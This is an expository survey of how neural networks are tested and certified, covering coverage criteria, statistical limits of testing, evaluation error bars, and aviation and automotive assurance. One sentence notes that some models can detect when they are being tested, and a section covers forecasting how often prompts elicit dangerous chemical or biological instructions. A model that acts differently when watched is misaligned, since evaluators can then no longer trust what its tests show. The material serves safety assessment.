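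In *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020) tested whether sets of images with higher neuron coverage fooled a network more often, looked more natural and produced a more even mix of answers. They took two standard methods for making adversarial examples and added a reward for spreading activity evenly across the neurons, which raises coverage. By changing the strength of the reward and other settings, they produced 2,095 sets of 100 images for eight networks.

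Of 64 correlations between coverage and the attacks' success rate, 2 were strongly positive and 33 were negative. On average, the attacks fooled the network 65 per cent of the time without a reward for coverage and 35 per cent with the strongest reward. Adding a second goal usually makes an attack less successful at its first, so any added reward would likely have caused some of this drop. Still, a tester who chose tests by their coverage score would prefer the ones that fool the network less often.

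Higher coverage also tended to make the images less natural, and it could skew the network's answers. In one experiment, Harel-Canada and colleagues started with 30 images of each digit and raised coverage by about 40 per cent. The network then labelled 45 per cent of the images "8", because eights already activate more neurons than other digits.

Harel-Canada and colleagues point out that even in ordinary software, code coverage may not correlate with finding defects. Testers still have a clear reason to want it, because a test can't reveal a bug in a line it doesn't run. Nobody has shown a similar link between neurons and faults. A network's mistake usually comes from many weights acting together, and two pictures can activate the same neurons even though the network gets only one right.

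### Two attempts to rescue it

Some studies were more favorable to coverage. Yan (2020) found that structural criteria, which count neurons or groups of them, and non-structural ones such as surprise adequacy complement each other. In 2023 a group led by Yuanyuan Yuan replied to the critics with a new criterion, Neural Coverage (NLC), which doesn't require choosing a threshold. NLC measures how much each neuron's output varies across the tests and how much each pair of neurons in a layer varies together. It averages the absolute values of these measurements within each layer, then adds the averages across layers.

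*Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (Kim, Humbatova and colleagues, 2026) found that adding tests can lower the NLC score. Suppose two tests give a neuron outputs of 10 and −10. The variance, which is the average squared distance from the mean, is 100. Adding two tests with outputs of 5 and −5 lowers it to 62.5.

Yuan's group had tried to prevent this by ignoring any test that lowers the score, but that makes the score depend on the order of the tests. If the outputs of 5 and −5 come first, the score is 25, and it rises to 62.5 when the other two are added. If the other two come first, the score starts at 100 and stays there. When Kim and colleagues shuffled real test sets 20 times, the lowest score for one ImageNet network was 10.42 per cent below the highest. The last layer also supplied more than 89 per cent of the total in every network, so NLC hardly measures the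 other layers. NLC has no maximum, so testers can't use it to decide when to stop.

Two of the reviewers, Kim and Yoo, had proposed surprise adequacy, a rival to NLC. But anyone can check the arithmetic, and the review is right that a measure of coverage shouldn't fall when testers run more tests.

Kim and colleagues recommend judging coverage criteria by whether they favour tests that catch known faults. Mutation testing is one source of known faults. Engineers plant faults in copies of a program, called mutants, and count how many mutants the tests catch, or "kill". The studies of expert-system checkers used planted faults in much the same way. DeepMutation, a 2018 method from Lei Ma and colleagues, applied mutation testing to neural networks. It can plant faults in the training data or the training program, or alter the trained network directly.

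Yuan's group had assumed that an ordinary test set must reveal faults better than images with small adversarial changes that leave the network's answers the same. In a trial with 101 mutants, the ordinary images killed 44 and the altered ones killed 46, a tiny difference but enough to refute the assumption. Mutation testing is also limited because its planted faults imitate developers' mistakes, such as a badly chosen training setting, while a network can learn something false from data without any such mistake. Kim and colleagues note that the field still has no comprehensive collection of real faults.

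Research on coverage had mostly concerned image networks until *Antidote or Placebo?* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested seven criteria, including NLC, on language models such as BERT, GPT-2, Llama-2 and T5. The team included Ma, who had led the work on DeepGauge. They began with 5,000 texts that a model handled correctly and made two altered copies of each, one with a change that caused an error and one with a similar change that didn't. For example, when a model had to decide whether two questions meant the same thing, misspelling "How" as "Htow" made no difference, but misspelling "medicine" as "medicwne" changed its answer.

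Adding the texts that caused errors raised most of the coverage scores, as earlier studies had found with images, but adding copies with harmless changes raised them almost as much. For models like GPT and Llama, neuron boundary coverage rose by 22.1 percentage points with the error-causing texts and by 21.6 with the harmless copies. Across all the criteria and types of model, the average difference between the two increases was about 0.3 points. The scores rose almost entirely because the text was new, whether or not the model got it wrong.

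Coverage did better as a measure of variety. The scores correctly reflected how widely the texts were spread in 26 of 33 configurations, and how evenly they were divided among categories in 30 of 33. This may help a tester notice that a test set is too uniform. The benefit is modest, though, because measuring coverage requires access to a model's internal activity, and a tester can often see an imbalance between categories by counting the labels.

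### Checking answers against each other

Metamorphic testing has had more success, and it doesn't require a measure of coverage. The tester states how the answers to related inputs should compare, without needing to know the right answer to any of them. For example, a tester who doesn't know the sine of 37 degrees can still know that it equals the sine of 143 degrees, so a program that gives different values for the two must be wrong.

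DeepTest, which Yuchi Tian and colleagues built in 2017, applied this to networks that steer cars. It alters photographs of a road, for instance by shifting them, changing the contrast or adding fog, and checks that the steering angle stays about the same. DeepTest used neuron coverage to choose its alterations, but coverage doesn't seem to have been essential. Harel-Canada and colleagues describe a later tool, DeepRoad, that used a trained network to add realistic rain and snow and exposed new faults without using coverage.

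In 2020, Marco Tulio Ribeiro and colleagues introduced CheckList, a behavioural testing method for language-processing models that uses only their inputs and outputs. For a model that rates how positive a restaurant review is, some tests are simple cases with an obvious answer, such as "I didn't enjoy the food", which should count as negative. Others are metamorphic tests, which check how the rating changes when the review is edited. Replacing one city's name with another shouldn't change the rating, and adding "the service was terrible" shouldn't raise it. The tests are grouped by ability, such as handling negation, so developers can tell from a failure what kind of language the model has trouble with.

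A search for adversarial examples also relies on a metamorphic relation. Sun and colleagues used the rule that an image very close to a correctly labelled one should get the same label, so that a person didn't have to judge every image.

Each of these relations is a small piece of a specification. Although nobody can define "shows a pedestrian" in terms of pixels, a tester can state that if a photograph shows a pedestrian, a slightly darker copy does too. The tester must still choose the right relation. A 6 turned upside down becomes a 9, so a digit network should change its answer, and a car may have good reason to behave differently in thick fog. Like the proofs about tiny changes to an image, these comparisons check only whether answers are consistent, not whether they are correct, so CheckList also includes cases with known answers.

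## How much can passing tests establish?

Suppose testers run a system N times and it never fails. Its failure rate may still be above zero, because a system that fails rarely will often get through N trials by luck. If each trial fails with probability p, and the trials are independent, the chance of a clean record is (1 − p)^N. At 95 per cent confidence, we can rule out any p that would produce a clean record less than 5 per cent of the time. The largest p that remains satisfies

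(1 − p)^N = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives N ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/N

Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 10,000 trials the limit is 0.03 per cent. The general bound for a held-out test allowed a wider margin, 1.2 percentage points for the same number of examples, because it has to cover all scores, not only perfect ones.

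A language model that gives no harmful answer to 10,000 test prompts may still fail on 0.03 per cent of prompts, which is 300,000 failures in a billion uses. The real number could be far lower, or zero, but the test can't establish that. If the model fails on one prompt in a million, a test of 10,000 prompts will miss the problem 99 times out of 100, and users will run into it about 1,000 times in a billion uses.

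### 340,000 years of testing

The best-known target for critical systems on airliners is less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, cite a calculation that makes the target look reasonable. A system that just met it would still have about a 10 per cent chance of one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years. Supporting the target takes 3 billion failure-free hours by the rule of three, which is about 340,000 years for one copy of the system, or 340 years for a thousand copies running day and night.

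Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, looked for ways around this and found none. Engineers can fix each bug as it appears, plot the falling failure rate, and extrapolate. But the projected rate has to reach the target, and each remaining bug takes longer to appear. They calculated that, for six programs from an earlier experiment, finding the last bug that had to be fixed would have taken between 45,000 and 680,000 years, depending on the program.

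Another idea was to have separate teams write three versions of a program and use the majority output. If each version fails on one input in a million, and the failures are independent, two versions fail together on only about 3 inputs in a trillion. But when John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 versions of one program written and ran them on a million inputs, the versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Programmers tend to make mistakes on the same hard cases. Testing also can't establish that joint failures are rare enough, because that would require observing an event as rare as the failure of the whole system.

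The argument is weaker for systems that act rarely. Butler and Finelli calculate that if a program handles one input a day, and a computer can test each input in a tenth of a second, the expected test time falls from over a million years to about 16 months. Reliability targets can also be lower. Littlewood and Strigini mention British nuclear guidance that doesn't allow anyone to assume safety software fails less often than once in 10,000 demands. Showing that software meets this limit takes about 30,000 failure-free tests, which is feasible.

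### Miles without a death

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a RAND Corporation report, applied the same rule to self-driving cars. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Dividing 3 by that rate gives the distance the cars would have to drive without a death, 275 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving around the clock at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to cover it.

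This minimum assumes that the cars kill nobody during the test. A single death would raise it to about 435 million miles. Showing that the cars are safer than human drivers takes far more miles, because the test must distinguish between two low death rates. The last column of the table below gives the miles needed for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a 20 per cent improvement.

| Event | Human rate per 100 million miles | Miles needed with no such event | Miles needed to show a 20 per cent improvement |
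|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 1.09 | 275 million | 11 billion |
| Reported injuries | 77 | 3.9 million | 161 million |
| Reported crashes | 190 | 1.6 million | 65 million |

Kalra and Paddock's figure of 400 years to drive 8.8 billion miles assumes a fleet of 100 cars. Derek Jones (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post to a mailing list for safety engineers, called the figure "just silly" and pointed out that 100,000 cars driving an hour a day would cover the distance in 14 years. That is true, but putting 100,000 cars on public roads is a commercial launch, and Kalra and Paddock were asking what developers could show before one. A practical compromise, based on their table, is to measure crashes and injuries first. This helps only if cars that crash less also kill fewer people, and that pattern among human drivers might not hold for automated cars.

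### What people knew before the test

The rule of three ignores everything except the test record. Littlewood and Strigini preferred a Bayesian calculation, which starts with how probable each failure rate seemed beforehand and updates that in light of the test. For somebody with no real prior opinion, the chance that a system runs for another t hours, after t₀ hours without failure, comes out as

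t₀ / (t₀ + t)

A system that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has an even chance of running for 1,000 more. A test would have to last a billion hours to establish an even chance of running for another billion.

Prior evidence can fill the gap, but it has to supply nearly all of the confidence. In one example, the system must have an even chance of surviving a million hours, and there is time to test it for only 1,000. An observer who puts that chance at 50 per cent after the test must have put it at about 46 per cent beforehand.

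Littlewood and Strigini doubted that anyone could justify such strong beliefs. If a development method has succeeded on all ten of ten projects, a simple Bayesian estimate gives it an 11 in 12 chance of succeeding on the next, which is far too low. Proofs can also contain errors, and they apply to a model of the system and its surroundings.

Littlewood and Strigini (2011) thought the basic message of their earlier work still held, though faster computers had made much longer simulated tests possible. They also denied having set any fixed numerical limit, and gave more weight to what they called the probability of perfection. A proof is evidence that a program has no faults. If a program is 99 per cent likely to have none, the chance that it ever fails because of a fault is at most 1 per cent, however long it runs, and no test of reasonable length could support such a claim.

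Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, calculated how much prior evidence can reduce the road testing a car needs. Engineers need to state only a partial belief, such as 90 per cent confidence that the car causes at most one death in 10 billion miles. The calculation then assumes the least favourable case that fits this belief. Either the car only just meets that goal, or it is only just worse than a human driver, which is the hardest kind of bad car to detect.

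The odds in favour of the car start at 9 to 1. Each mile without a death multiplies them by a tiny amount, and after n miles they are

9 × e^((1.09 × 10⁻⁸ − 10⁻¹⁰) n)

The odds must reach 19 to 1 for 95 per cent confidence, which takes about 69 million miles, a quarter of the RAND figure. With a prior confidence of 50 per cent, it takes about 273 million miles, almost the same as RAND's figure. With a prior confidence of 10 per cent, it takes 476 million, so the rule of three would require too few miles for a car that engineers had good reason to distrust.

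The saving is real if the 90 per cent figure is justified. Zhao and colleagues suggest justifying it with a simple safety system that can stop the car. The system would contain no learned component, so engineers could verify it by conventional means.

### When the rule breaks down

The calculation treats the tests as random draws from real use. Littlewood and Strigini observe that the same operating system can be reliable at one site and unreliable at another, and that nobody knows how to convert one site's reliability figure into the other's. A developer's test prompts may similarly differ from what the public types, and some models can detect when they are being tested.

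Trials may also be copies of one another. Suppose the 10,000 prompts are 100 requests, each reworded 100 times, and the model treats every rewording alike. Then N is 100 and the limit is 3 per cent, or 30 million failures in a billion uses. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) extends the Bayesian method to an assessor who doubts that successive test miles are independent. It shows that a few failures can allow confidence to grow towards certainty as testing goes on, because an unbroken run of successes might only mean that each mile was much like the last.

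Changing a system resets the count of passed tests, because a fix may introduce a worse fault than the one it removes. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) therefore requires all the testing behind a reliability claim to use one version of the software. Developers update language models and self-driving cars constantly, so under this rule they would have to keep restarting the count. Zhao and colleagues would let engineers carry over some of the evidence if they can justify a belief about how the new version compares with the old one.

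An adversary undermines the calculation most, because p is the failure rate on randomly drawn inputs and an attacker picks inputs deliberately. Szegedy's group, for example, took a digit network that rarely failed on ordinary test images and made it fail on every image in its training set. Security against an attacker depends on how much effort it takes to find a failure, and a clean record on random inputs is little evidence of that.

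### Forecasting failures nobody has seen

A pass-or-fail result discards information about near misses. A language model's output is partly random, so a prompt that gets a refusal on the first attempt may get a harmful answer on the thousandth. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measure the probability of a harmful answer, which they call the elicitation probability, for each prompt in a small sample. They then use the highest values to predict the highest probability in a much larger set of prompts.

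Extreme value theory, the statistics of rare extremes such as record floods, suggests how those highest values should grow. If q is the elicitation probability that only one prompt in n exceeds, −ln q should fall as a power of n, at least for large n. Suppose that in a sample of 1,000 prompts, one in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10⁻⁶, and one in 1,000 has at least 10⁻⁴. The tenfold increase in n shrinks the size of the exponent from 6 to 4, or to two-thirds of what it was. Two more tenfold increases shrink it to 2.67 and then 1.78, so we should expect the worst of 100,000 prompts to elicit the behaviour about 1.7 per cent of the time. Jones and colleagues extrapolate in this way by fitting a straight line, on suitable scales, to the ten highest values in the sample.

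The researchers tested the forecasting method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts to predict the worst of 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts came within a factor of ten of the actual value 72 per cent of the time. The average miss, on a logarithmic scale, was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts were far off. The forecasts were too low 34 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to the whole sample.

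Most of these trials measured the probability of a specific harmful sentence, which takes little compute. In a smaller and more realistic trial, Jones and colleagues sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a telltale keyword. In 75 per cent of cases, they correctly predicted whether the worst prompt would work more than half the time.

Many prompts that don't look dangerous individually can also add up to a large risk. If 10,000 prompts each have a 1 in 10,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, somebody who tries them all has a 63 per cent chance of getting at least one.

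This is a clear improvement on counting failures, since it can warn of failures when the count is zero. But Jones and colleagues assume that the sample and the later prompts come from the same source, and they did not test attackers who adapt to the model's answers. They checked forecasts over at most three orders of magnitude, and suggest that reaching billions of prompts needs only slightly more extrapolation. Butler and Finelli's objection to extending a line applies here too, because nobody can check whether the line stays straight where testing is impractical.

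### Error bars on a score

Most evaluations of language models produce a score below 100 per cent, often without any indication of how much of it is due to chance. Miller (2024) sets out the standard remedy in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*. If a model gets a share s of n independent questions right, the standard error is √(s(1 − s)/n), and a 95 per cent interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the score. A score of 80 per cent on 500 questions therefore has a margin of error of about 3.5 percentage points.

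Comparing two models on the same questions allows more precision, because the same questions are usually hard for both. Suppose one model scores 80 per cent and another 77 per cent on 1,000 questions. If we treat the scores as unrelated, the uncertainty in the difference is 3.6 points, so the lead could be luck. If we instead take the difference between the models' results on each question, and the correlation between those results is 0.5, the uncertainty falls to about 2.5 points, so the lead is probably real.

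*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) shows that the usual formula typically makes error bars much too small on tests with fewer than a few hundred questions, and recommends Bayesian and other alternatives. In the extreme case of a model that gets 100 out of 100, s(1 − s) is zero, so the formula gives error bars of zero width, whereas the rule of three allows an error rate of up to 3 per cent.

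Related questions weaken the evidence from test scores as well as from clean records. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about 588 passages. Miller found that accounting for the shared passages tripled the standard error, which makes the test about as informative as 1,000 unrelated questions.

*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) measured the effect on school mathematics problems generated from templates by changing only details such as names and numbers. Across repeated draws of 100 problems, one small model's score had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when every problem came from a different template, and 9.2 points when ten templates supplied ten problems each. With ten templates, the usual 95 per cent intervals contained the model's score on the full set only 51 per cent of the time.

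Qiu uses earlier results to estimate how strongly problems from one source resemble each other, and widens the intervals to match. For the template problems, the widened intervals contained the score being estimated between 93 and 98 per cent of the time. The method also worked on SWE-bench Verified, whose tasks come from 12 projects. When all 40 tasks in a test came from a single project, the usual intervals contained a system's score on the full set 83 per cent of the time. Widening them using the public results of ten earlier systems raised that to about 95 per cent. An alternative method resamples whole projects from the test itself. Because the test had only one project to resample, this method's intervals never contained the full-set score.

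## How are learned components certified for aircraft and cars?

No test of reasonable length can show that a system fails less than once in a billion hours, so aviation authorities approve flight software mainly on evidence of how engineers built and checked it. American and European authorities accept the guidance in DO-178C, which an international committee published in 2011. Engineers first work out the worst effect a software failure could have on the flight. This effect determines the software's assurance level, and software whose failure could do more harm needs more evidence.

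| Level | Worst effect of a failure | What the tests must exercise |
|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic, usually the loss of the aircraft | Every statement, both outcomes of every decision, and each condition's own effect on the outcome |
| B | Hazardous, such as serious injuries or deaths among a few people on board | Every statement and both outcomes of every decision |
| C | Major, such as a significant increase in the crew's workload | Every statement |
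| D | Minor, such as a routine change of flight plan | No set share of the code |
| E | None | Nothing |

At level C and above, engineers must trace each requirement through the design to the code that implements it and the tests that check it. They must also trace every piece of code back to a requirement. They write the tests from the requirements, then measure how much of the code the tests exercise. Level A also requires modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), which Sun and colleagues later adapted to neurons.

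Suppose a requirement says that a warning must sound whenever the aircraft is below 500 feet with its landing gear up. The programmer has a normal landing in mind and makes the warning depend on the flaps too. The tester also pictures a normal landing, and extends the flaps in every test:

| Below 500 feet | Gear up | Flaps extended | Warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Sounds |
| No | Yes | Yes | Silent |
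| Yes | No | Yes | Silent |

All three tests pass. They run every line and produce both outcomes, which is enough for level B. Level A also requires a pair of tests in which only the flaps change and the warning changes with them. When the engineers look for that pair, they find that a pilot who approaches with the flaps retracted and the gear up gets no warning. The coverage rule has led them to a condition in the code that doesn't correspond to any requirement. Meeting the rule can take as few as 11 tests for a decision with ten conditions, compared with 1,024 to test every combination.

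### Where a trained network breaks the chain

A network might use a camera on an aircraft's nose to estimate how far the aircraft is from the centreline of a taxiway. Engineers can still write the overall requirement, for example that the estimate must be within half a metre of the true distance. Under DO-178C, they would next break this down into requirements detailed enough to code, which would mean defining which patterns of pixels are a centreline. Nobody can do that, so labelled photographs replace the detailed requirements.

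Tracing then fails as well, because the behaviour comes from the weights, and no weight corresponds to a requirement. Engineers can fully trace only the short code that multiplies and adds. Coverage also stops being useful, as Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (2025). In the landing-gear rule, somebody could see the condition about the flaps and question it. But if the taxiing network has learned to follow the tyre marks that usually run beside the line, nobody can point to the weight responsible, and tests will reveal the mistake only if they include a taxiway without tyre marks.

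Converting a network to run on an aircraft can also change its answers, because the small onboard computer may round numbers differently or use different software from the powerful computers on which developers trained it. Engineers can use DO-178C to show that the onboard computer performs the network's arithmetic correctly, but not that the network's answers give the centreline's position correctly.

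### NASA's F-15

NASA had run into these problems well before deep learning. Its Intelligent Flight Control System project, which ran from the late 1990s into the 2000s, put neural networks into the flight controls of a modified F-15 fighter. An aircraft that has lost part of a wing or tail responds differently to its controls, and the networks were supposed to adjust the commands so that the pilot could still fly it. The early flights used a network that engineers had trained beforehand. On later flights, a network adapted in the air while the team simulated damage, for example by locking one of the movable tail surfaces.

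Testing gives less assurance about a network that learns in flight than about a fixed one, because the network keeps changing after engineers have tested it. NASA's engineers could prove that the adaptation would stay stable, but only for a model of the aircraft and under assumptions about the damage. They therefore limited how far the network could change the commands and kept the conventional controller ready to take over. NASA researchers also worked on tools to estimate during flight how far to trust the network's output. The F-15 was a research aircraft with a test pilot on board, so the system did not have to meet the rules for airliners, but later programmes also kept a learned component within conventional limits.

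### Assured Autonomy

In August 2017, DARPA announced Assured Autonomy, a research programme for vehicles with learned components, which it calls learning-enabled components (DARPA, 2017). DARPA rejected road-style trials as the only evidence of safety because they would take millions of runs and perhaps decades, and it thought simulation gave little confidence about rare disasters. It also noted that existing standards are based on the assumption that a system stops learning once it is in service.

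DARPA's alternative was continual assurance, which its *Assured Autonomy* defines as assurance that engineers give provisionally at design time and then monitor, update and evaluate during operation, as the system and its surroundings change. Some of the evidence therefore comes from software that checks the system during every trip, whereas under DO-178C nearly all of it exists before the system enters service.

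Research teams tried their tools on three kinds of vehicle over the first 18 months, according to DARPA's *Progressing Towards Assuredly Safer Autonomous Systems* (2020). HRL Laboratories worked with the US Army on a small off-road vehicle, the Polaris MRZR, whose learned component sorted laser measurements into ground and obstacles. HRL wrote computer-checked safety proofs about mathematical models of the learned components and added a monitor that measured how far the real vehicle departed from its model. The monitor partly answers Brian Cantwell Smith's complaint that nobody had a theory of how models relate to the world. It doesn't supply such a theory, but it can warn that the proof no longer applies, provided the departure shows up in something it measures.

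Vanderbilt University and the University of Pennsylvania worked with Northrop Grumman on an undersea vehicle that inspected equipment on the seabed without a map. Its learned component let the vehicle do in one mission what would usually take several. The result is much stronger evidence of the component's usefulness than of its safety.

Boeing provided the third platform, a simulator and a small test aircraft that had to follow a centreline and avoid obstacles on the ground. In the live exercise, the safety software detected an obstacle and steered the aircraft around it. When the team obscured the camera or added noise to its pictures, the software stopped the aircraft until it could safely continue. Collins Aerospace, working with Stanford University, the Kestrel Institute and the University of Minnesota, simulated a defect in the learned component of Boeing's taxiing system. A run-time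 monitor, a program that checks the system while it operates, intervened and kept the aircraft safe.

A monitor of this kind can be far simpler than the network it guards. Suppose an aircraft taxis at 10 metres a second, the monitor and brakes take one second to respond, and the brakes then take off 2 metres a second every second. The aircraft covers 10 metres before it starts braking and another 10²/(2 × 2) = 25 metres before it stops. If it is heading 6 degrees away from the centreline, those 35 metres carry it sideways by

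35 × sin 6° ≈ 3.7 metres

The monitor must therefore act while the aircraft is still more than 3.7 metres, plus a margin for error, from the taxiway's edge. Engineers can prove that this rule works whatever the network does, as long as the brakes perform as stated and the heading gets no worse during the stop. The rule takes a few lines of code, and engineers can trace each line to a requirement.

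The monitor has to locate the edge of the taxiway. If it relies on the same camera and network, it will share their mistakes, so it needs another source, such as satellite positioning and a surveyed map. It also needs a safe fallback, such as stopping, which an aircraft can nearly always do on a taxiway but never in the air.

In the taxiing demonstrations, the teams planted the faults themselves, so the results show that a monitor can catch a failure but not how often it would miss one. Sandeep Neema, who ran the programme, said in 2020 that the tools still had to scale up, cover more hazards, cope better with changing surroundings and choose better responses in an emergency. DARPA's later *Assured Autonomy (Briefing Charts)* lists among the programme's results a public set of tools, a community of researchers and a contest for verifying neural networks, but says that challenges remain for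 safety-critical use. An American report on work from 2021 to 2024, *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), also examined run-time assurance and concluded that aviation still needs significant advances in assurance and new certification processes.

### Europe's learning assurance

In a March 2024 concept paper, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) proposed learning assurance, a set of planned steps to show that developers have found and corrected the errors in a learning process. EASA wants enough evidence to be confident that the learned component meets its requirements, works on new data and withstands disturbances.

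Engineers often draw ordinary development as a V that goes down from requirements to code and back up through tests of larger and larger parts. EASA adds a second V for the learning, which makes a W. The work starts with the operational design domain, a precise description of the conditions in which the component may operate. For the taxiing network, these might be dry, painted taxiways in daylight, at speeds of up to 10 metres a second.

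The operational design domain determines what data the developers must collect. They set requirements for how complete, accurate and representative the data must be, check the data against them, and record where everything came from, so that an investigator can later reconstruct how a particular version of the network was produced. They keep separate data for training, for adjusting the design and for the final test. After training, they have to show that the network still performs well on new data and when its input is slightly disturbed. Finally, they show that converting the network for the onboard computer hasn't made it worse, and then return to the ordinary development process.

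In one of its objectives, LM-04, EASA asks developers for quantified generalization bounds. This was demanding, because Zhang and colleagues had shown in 2016 that the classical bounds did badly on deep networks. EASA acknowledged that the technology might not yet be able to meet some of its objectives, and initiated a two-year project, MLEAP, to look for ways of meeting them. The EU's Horizon Europe research programme funded the project, and Airbus Protect, the French testing laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis carried it out. They used three cases: transcribing air traffic control radio, finding damage in photographs of aircraft, and the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks.

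*MLEAP* (Belkacem, Ioualalen and colleagues, 2024), the project's final report, found that some bounds were precise for networks of moderate size, but that the bounds were inconclusive for deep networks. It recommends supplementing them with statistical tests, simulation and analysis of the network's errors. It also warns that a technical score may mean little to the people who run the aircraft. For example, the damage detector's target was 95 per cent accuracy, but whether that is acceptable depends on which kinds of damage make up the other 5 per cent.

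Showing that the data are complete was at least as hard. Belkacem and colleagues identified more than 15 factors that affect whether a dataset is complete and representative, and no method they tried could isolate even some of them. An expert always had to interpret the results. Even five kinds of weather, four levels of light, three surfaces and 20 airports make 1,200 combinations, and the developers may not have thought of the condition that matters.

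The findings on robustness match the record of neural-network verifiers, whose proofs mostly cover only the area around particular inputs. Belkacem and colleagues recommend combining formal and statistical methods, and using expert judgement and field trials where those methods are not enough. Werner (2026) observes in *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* that EASA tells developers what they must show, but that no regulatory guidance yet specifies which tools and methods to use.

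EASA responded to these gaps by limiting what it would approve. Under the 2024 paper, it initially accepts components trained by supervised learning, where the training examples come with correct answers, only if a failure would be classed as no worse than "major", which rules out levels A and B. For components trained without labelled answers, it accepts only level D. It also does not let developers assign a lower level to individual parts inside a learned component.

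In November 2025 EASA published its first proposed AI rules for aviation, which respond to the requirements for high-risk systems in the EU's AI Act. The rules set general standards for systems that assist people or work with them. Comments closed in March 2026, and EASA had not yet responded to them in September, according to Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*. A second proposal is to apply the general standards to particular areas of aviation. In June 2026, EASA (2026) also released a draft of its next concept paper, which adds reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) and operations with no human present. EASA (2026) told Asian and Pacific authorities that putting a human "in the loop" is not enough, since people may trust a system too much or too little.

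### The American approach and the joint standard

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) started with individual applications rather than general guidance. It keeps its existing process where it can and settles new questions case by case in documents called issue papers. Its 2024 roadmap distinguishes "learned" AI, whose weights no longer change, from "learning" AI, which adapts in service, and starts with learned AI.

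An early case is a small Collins Aerospace network that recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot. It replaces a conventional algorithm that needed much more computing. Collins described the network, the conditions for its use, the training data and the test results, and the FAA agreed on how this evidence could satisfy its rules. Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works for Collins, take this as proof that existing processes can accommodate new algorithms. The case is encouraging but easy, because the function is level D and the pilot can ignore a poor recommendation.

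The FAA also wants evidence about the finished network more than about the process that produced it. It has told industry to measure how closely the network matches its data, and to estimate how large its errors will be in use and how confident they can be in that estimate. Developers should also measure how much a small change in input changes the output, check that the data cover every valid input, and test what the network does outside its intended conditions.

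DO-178C's process rules have decades of safe flying behind them, but no way of training a network has a comparable record, which is a good reason to prefer measuring the finished network. Stricter safety targets require more testing, however. Authorities generally tolerate a major failure about once in 100,000 flight hours, and by the rule of three, supporting that claim takes about 300,000 hours without one. A hundred copies in a realistic simulator could run that in about four months. The target for catastrophic failures is 10,000 times stricter. EASA excludes levels A and B, citing limited experience and missing methods, but its limit also falls roughly where testing stops being practical.

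Manufacturers want one process that both authorities accept, as they have with DO-178C, because otherwise they may have to certify the same system twice. Since 2019 a joint committee of two standards bodies, EUROCAE and SAE International, has been working on a standard for machine learning, called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in America. The draft adopts EASA's W-shaped process and learning assurance. Consistent with its own approach, the FAA is concerned that the draft contains too much about process and too little about evaluating the finished network.

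The first edition of the standard will cover only supervised learning, with weights that stay fixed in service, and nothing above level C. SAE International & EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), an August 2025 presentation, reported that a first ballot had drawn about 1,800 comments and that the committee aimed to publish in June 2026. In late October 2026, EUROCAE's *Artificial Intelligence*, the committee's web page, still listed the standard as a draft, with a target date of 31 December 2026. Companion documents with worked examples and a study of reinforcement learning are targeted for mid-2027.

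### Three standards for cars

Certification is weaker for cars than for aircraft. American manufacturers certify their own vehicles against federal rules, without a regulator approving each model, and the main international standards on software and AI are voluntary unless a law or a customer requires them. Driverless taxis already depend on trained networks to detect pedestrians, even though a missed detection could kill someone. Aviation authorities still keep such networks out of systems at their two most critical safety levels.

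ISO 26262, first published in 2011, deals with malfunctions in a car's electrical and electronic systems. It rates each hazard by how severe the harm could be (1 to 3), how often the car is in a situation where it could happen (1 to 4), and how hard it would be for people to avoid the harm (1 to 3). The three scores set a safety level from A to D, with D the strictest, the reverse of aviation's order. The standard presents the levels in a table, which is equivalent to adding the scores, where 10 gives D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. Sudden full braking on a motorway could score 3 + 4 + 3 = 10, which gives D. If the situation were rarer and scored 2 for frequency, the total would be 8, which gives B.

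For a network that detects pedestrians, ISO 26262 mainly addresses whether the car runs the network correctly. For example, the computer needs a way to detect a memory fault that could flip a bit in one of the weights. The standard also calls for engineers to develop software from requirements and measure code coverage, and it strongly recommends MC/DC at level D. These rules leave the same gap as DO-178C, because a network can miss a pedestrian even when all the hardware and code work as intended.

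In March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road. American investigators found that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the crash. But the software kept switching between classifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or something else, and it was not designed to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. The safety driver was looking at a phone.

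ISO 21448, published in full in 2022, covers hazards that arise without a malfunction, from design shortcomings or foreseeable misuse. Developers look for triggering conditions, such as low sun behind a pedestrian, and then improve the system or restrict its use. The standard divides situations into four groups, according to whether they are hazardous and whether the developers know about them. Developers aim to make the two hazardous groups small enough to accept. They can work through known hazards one at a time, but they have to search for unknown ones through driving, simulation and analysis, and can't be sure of finding them all.

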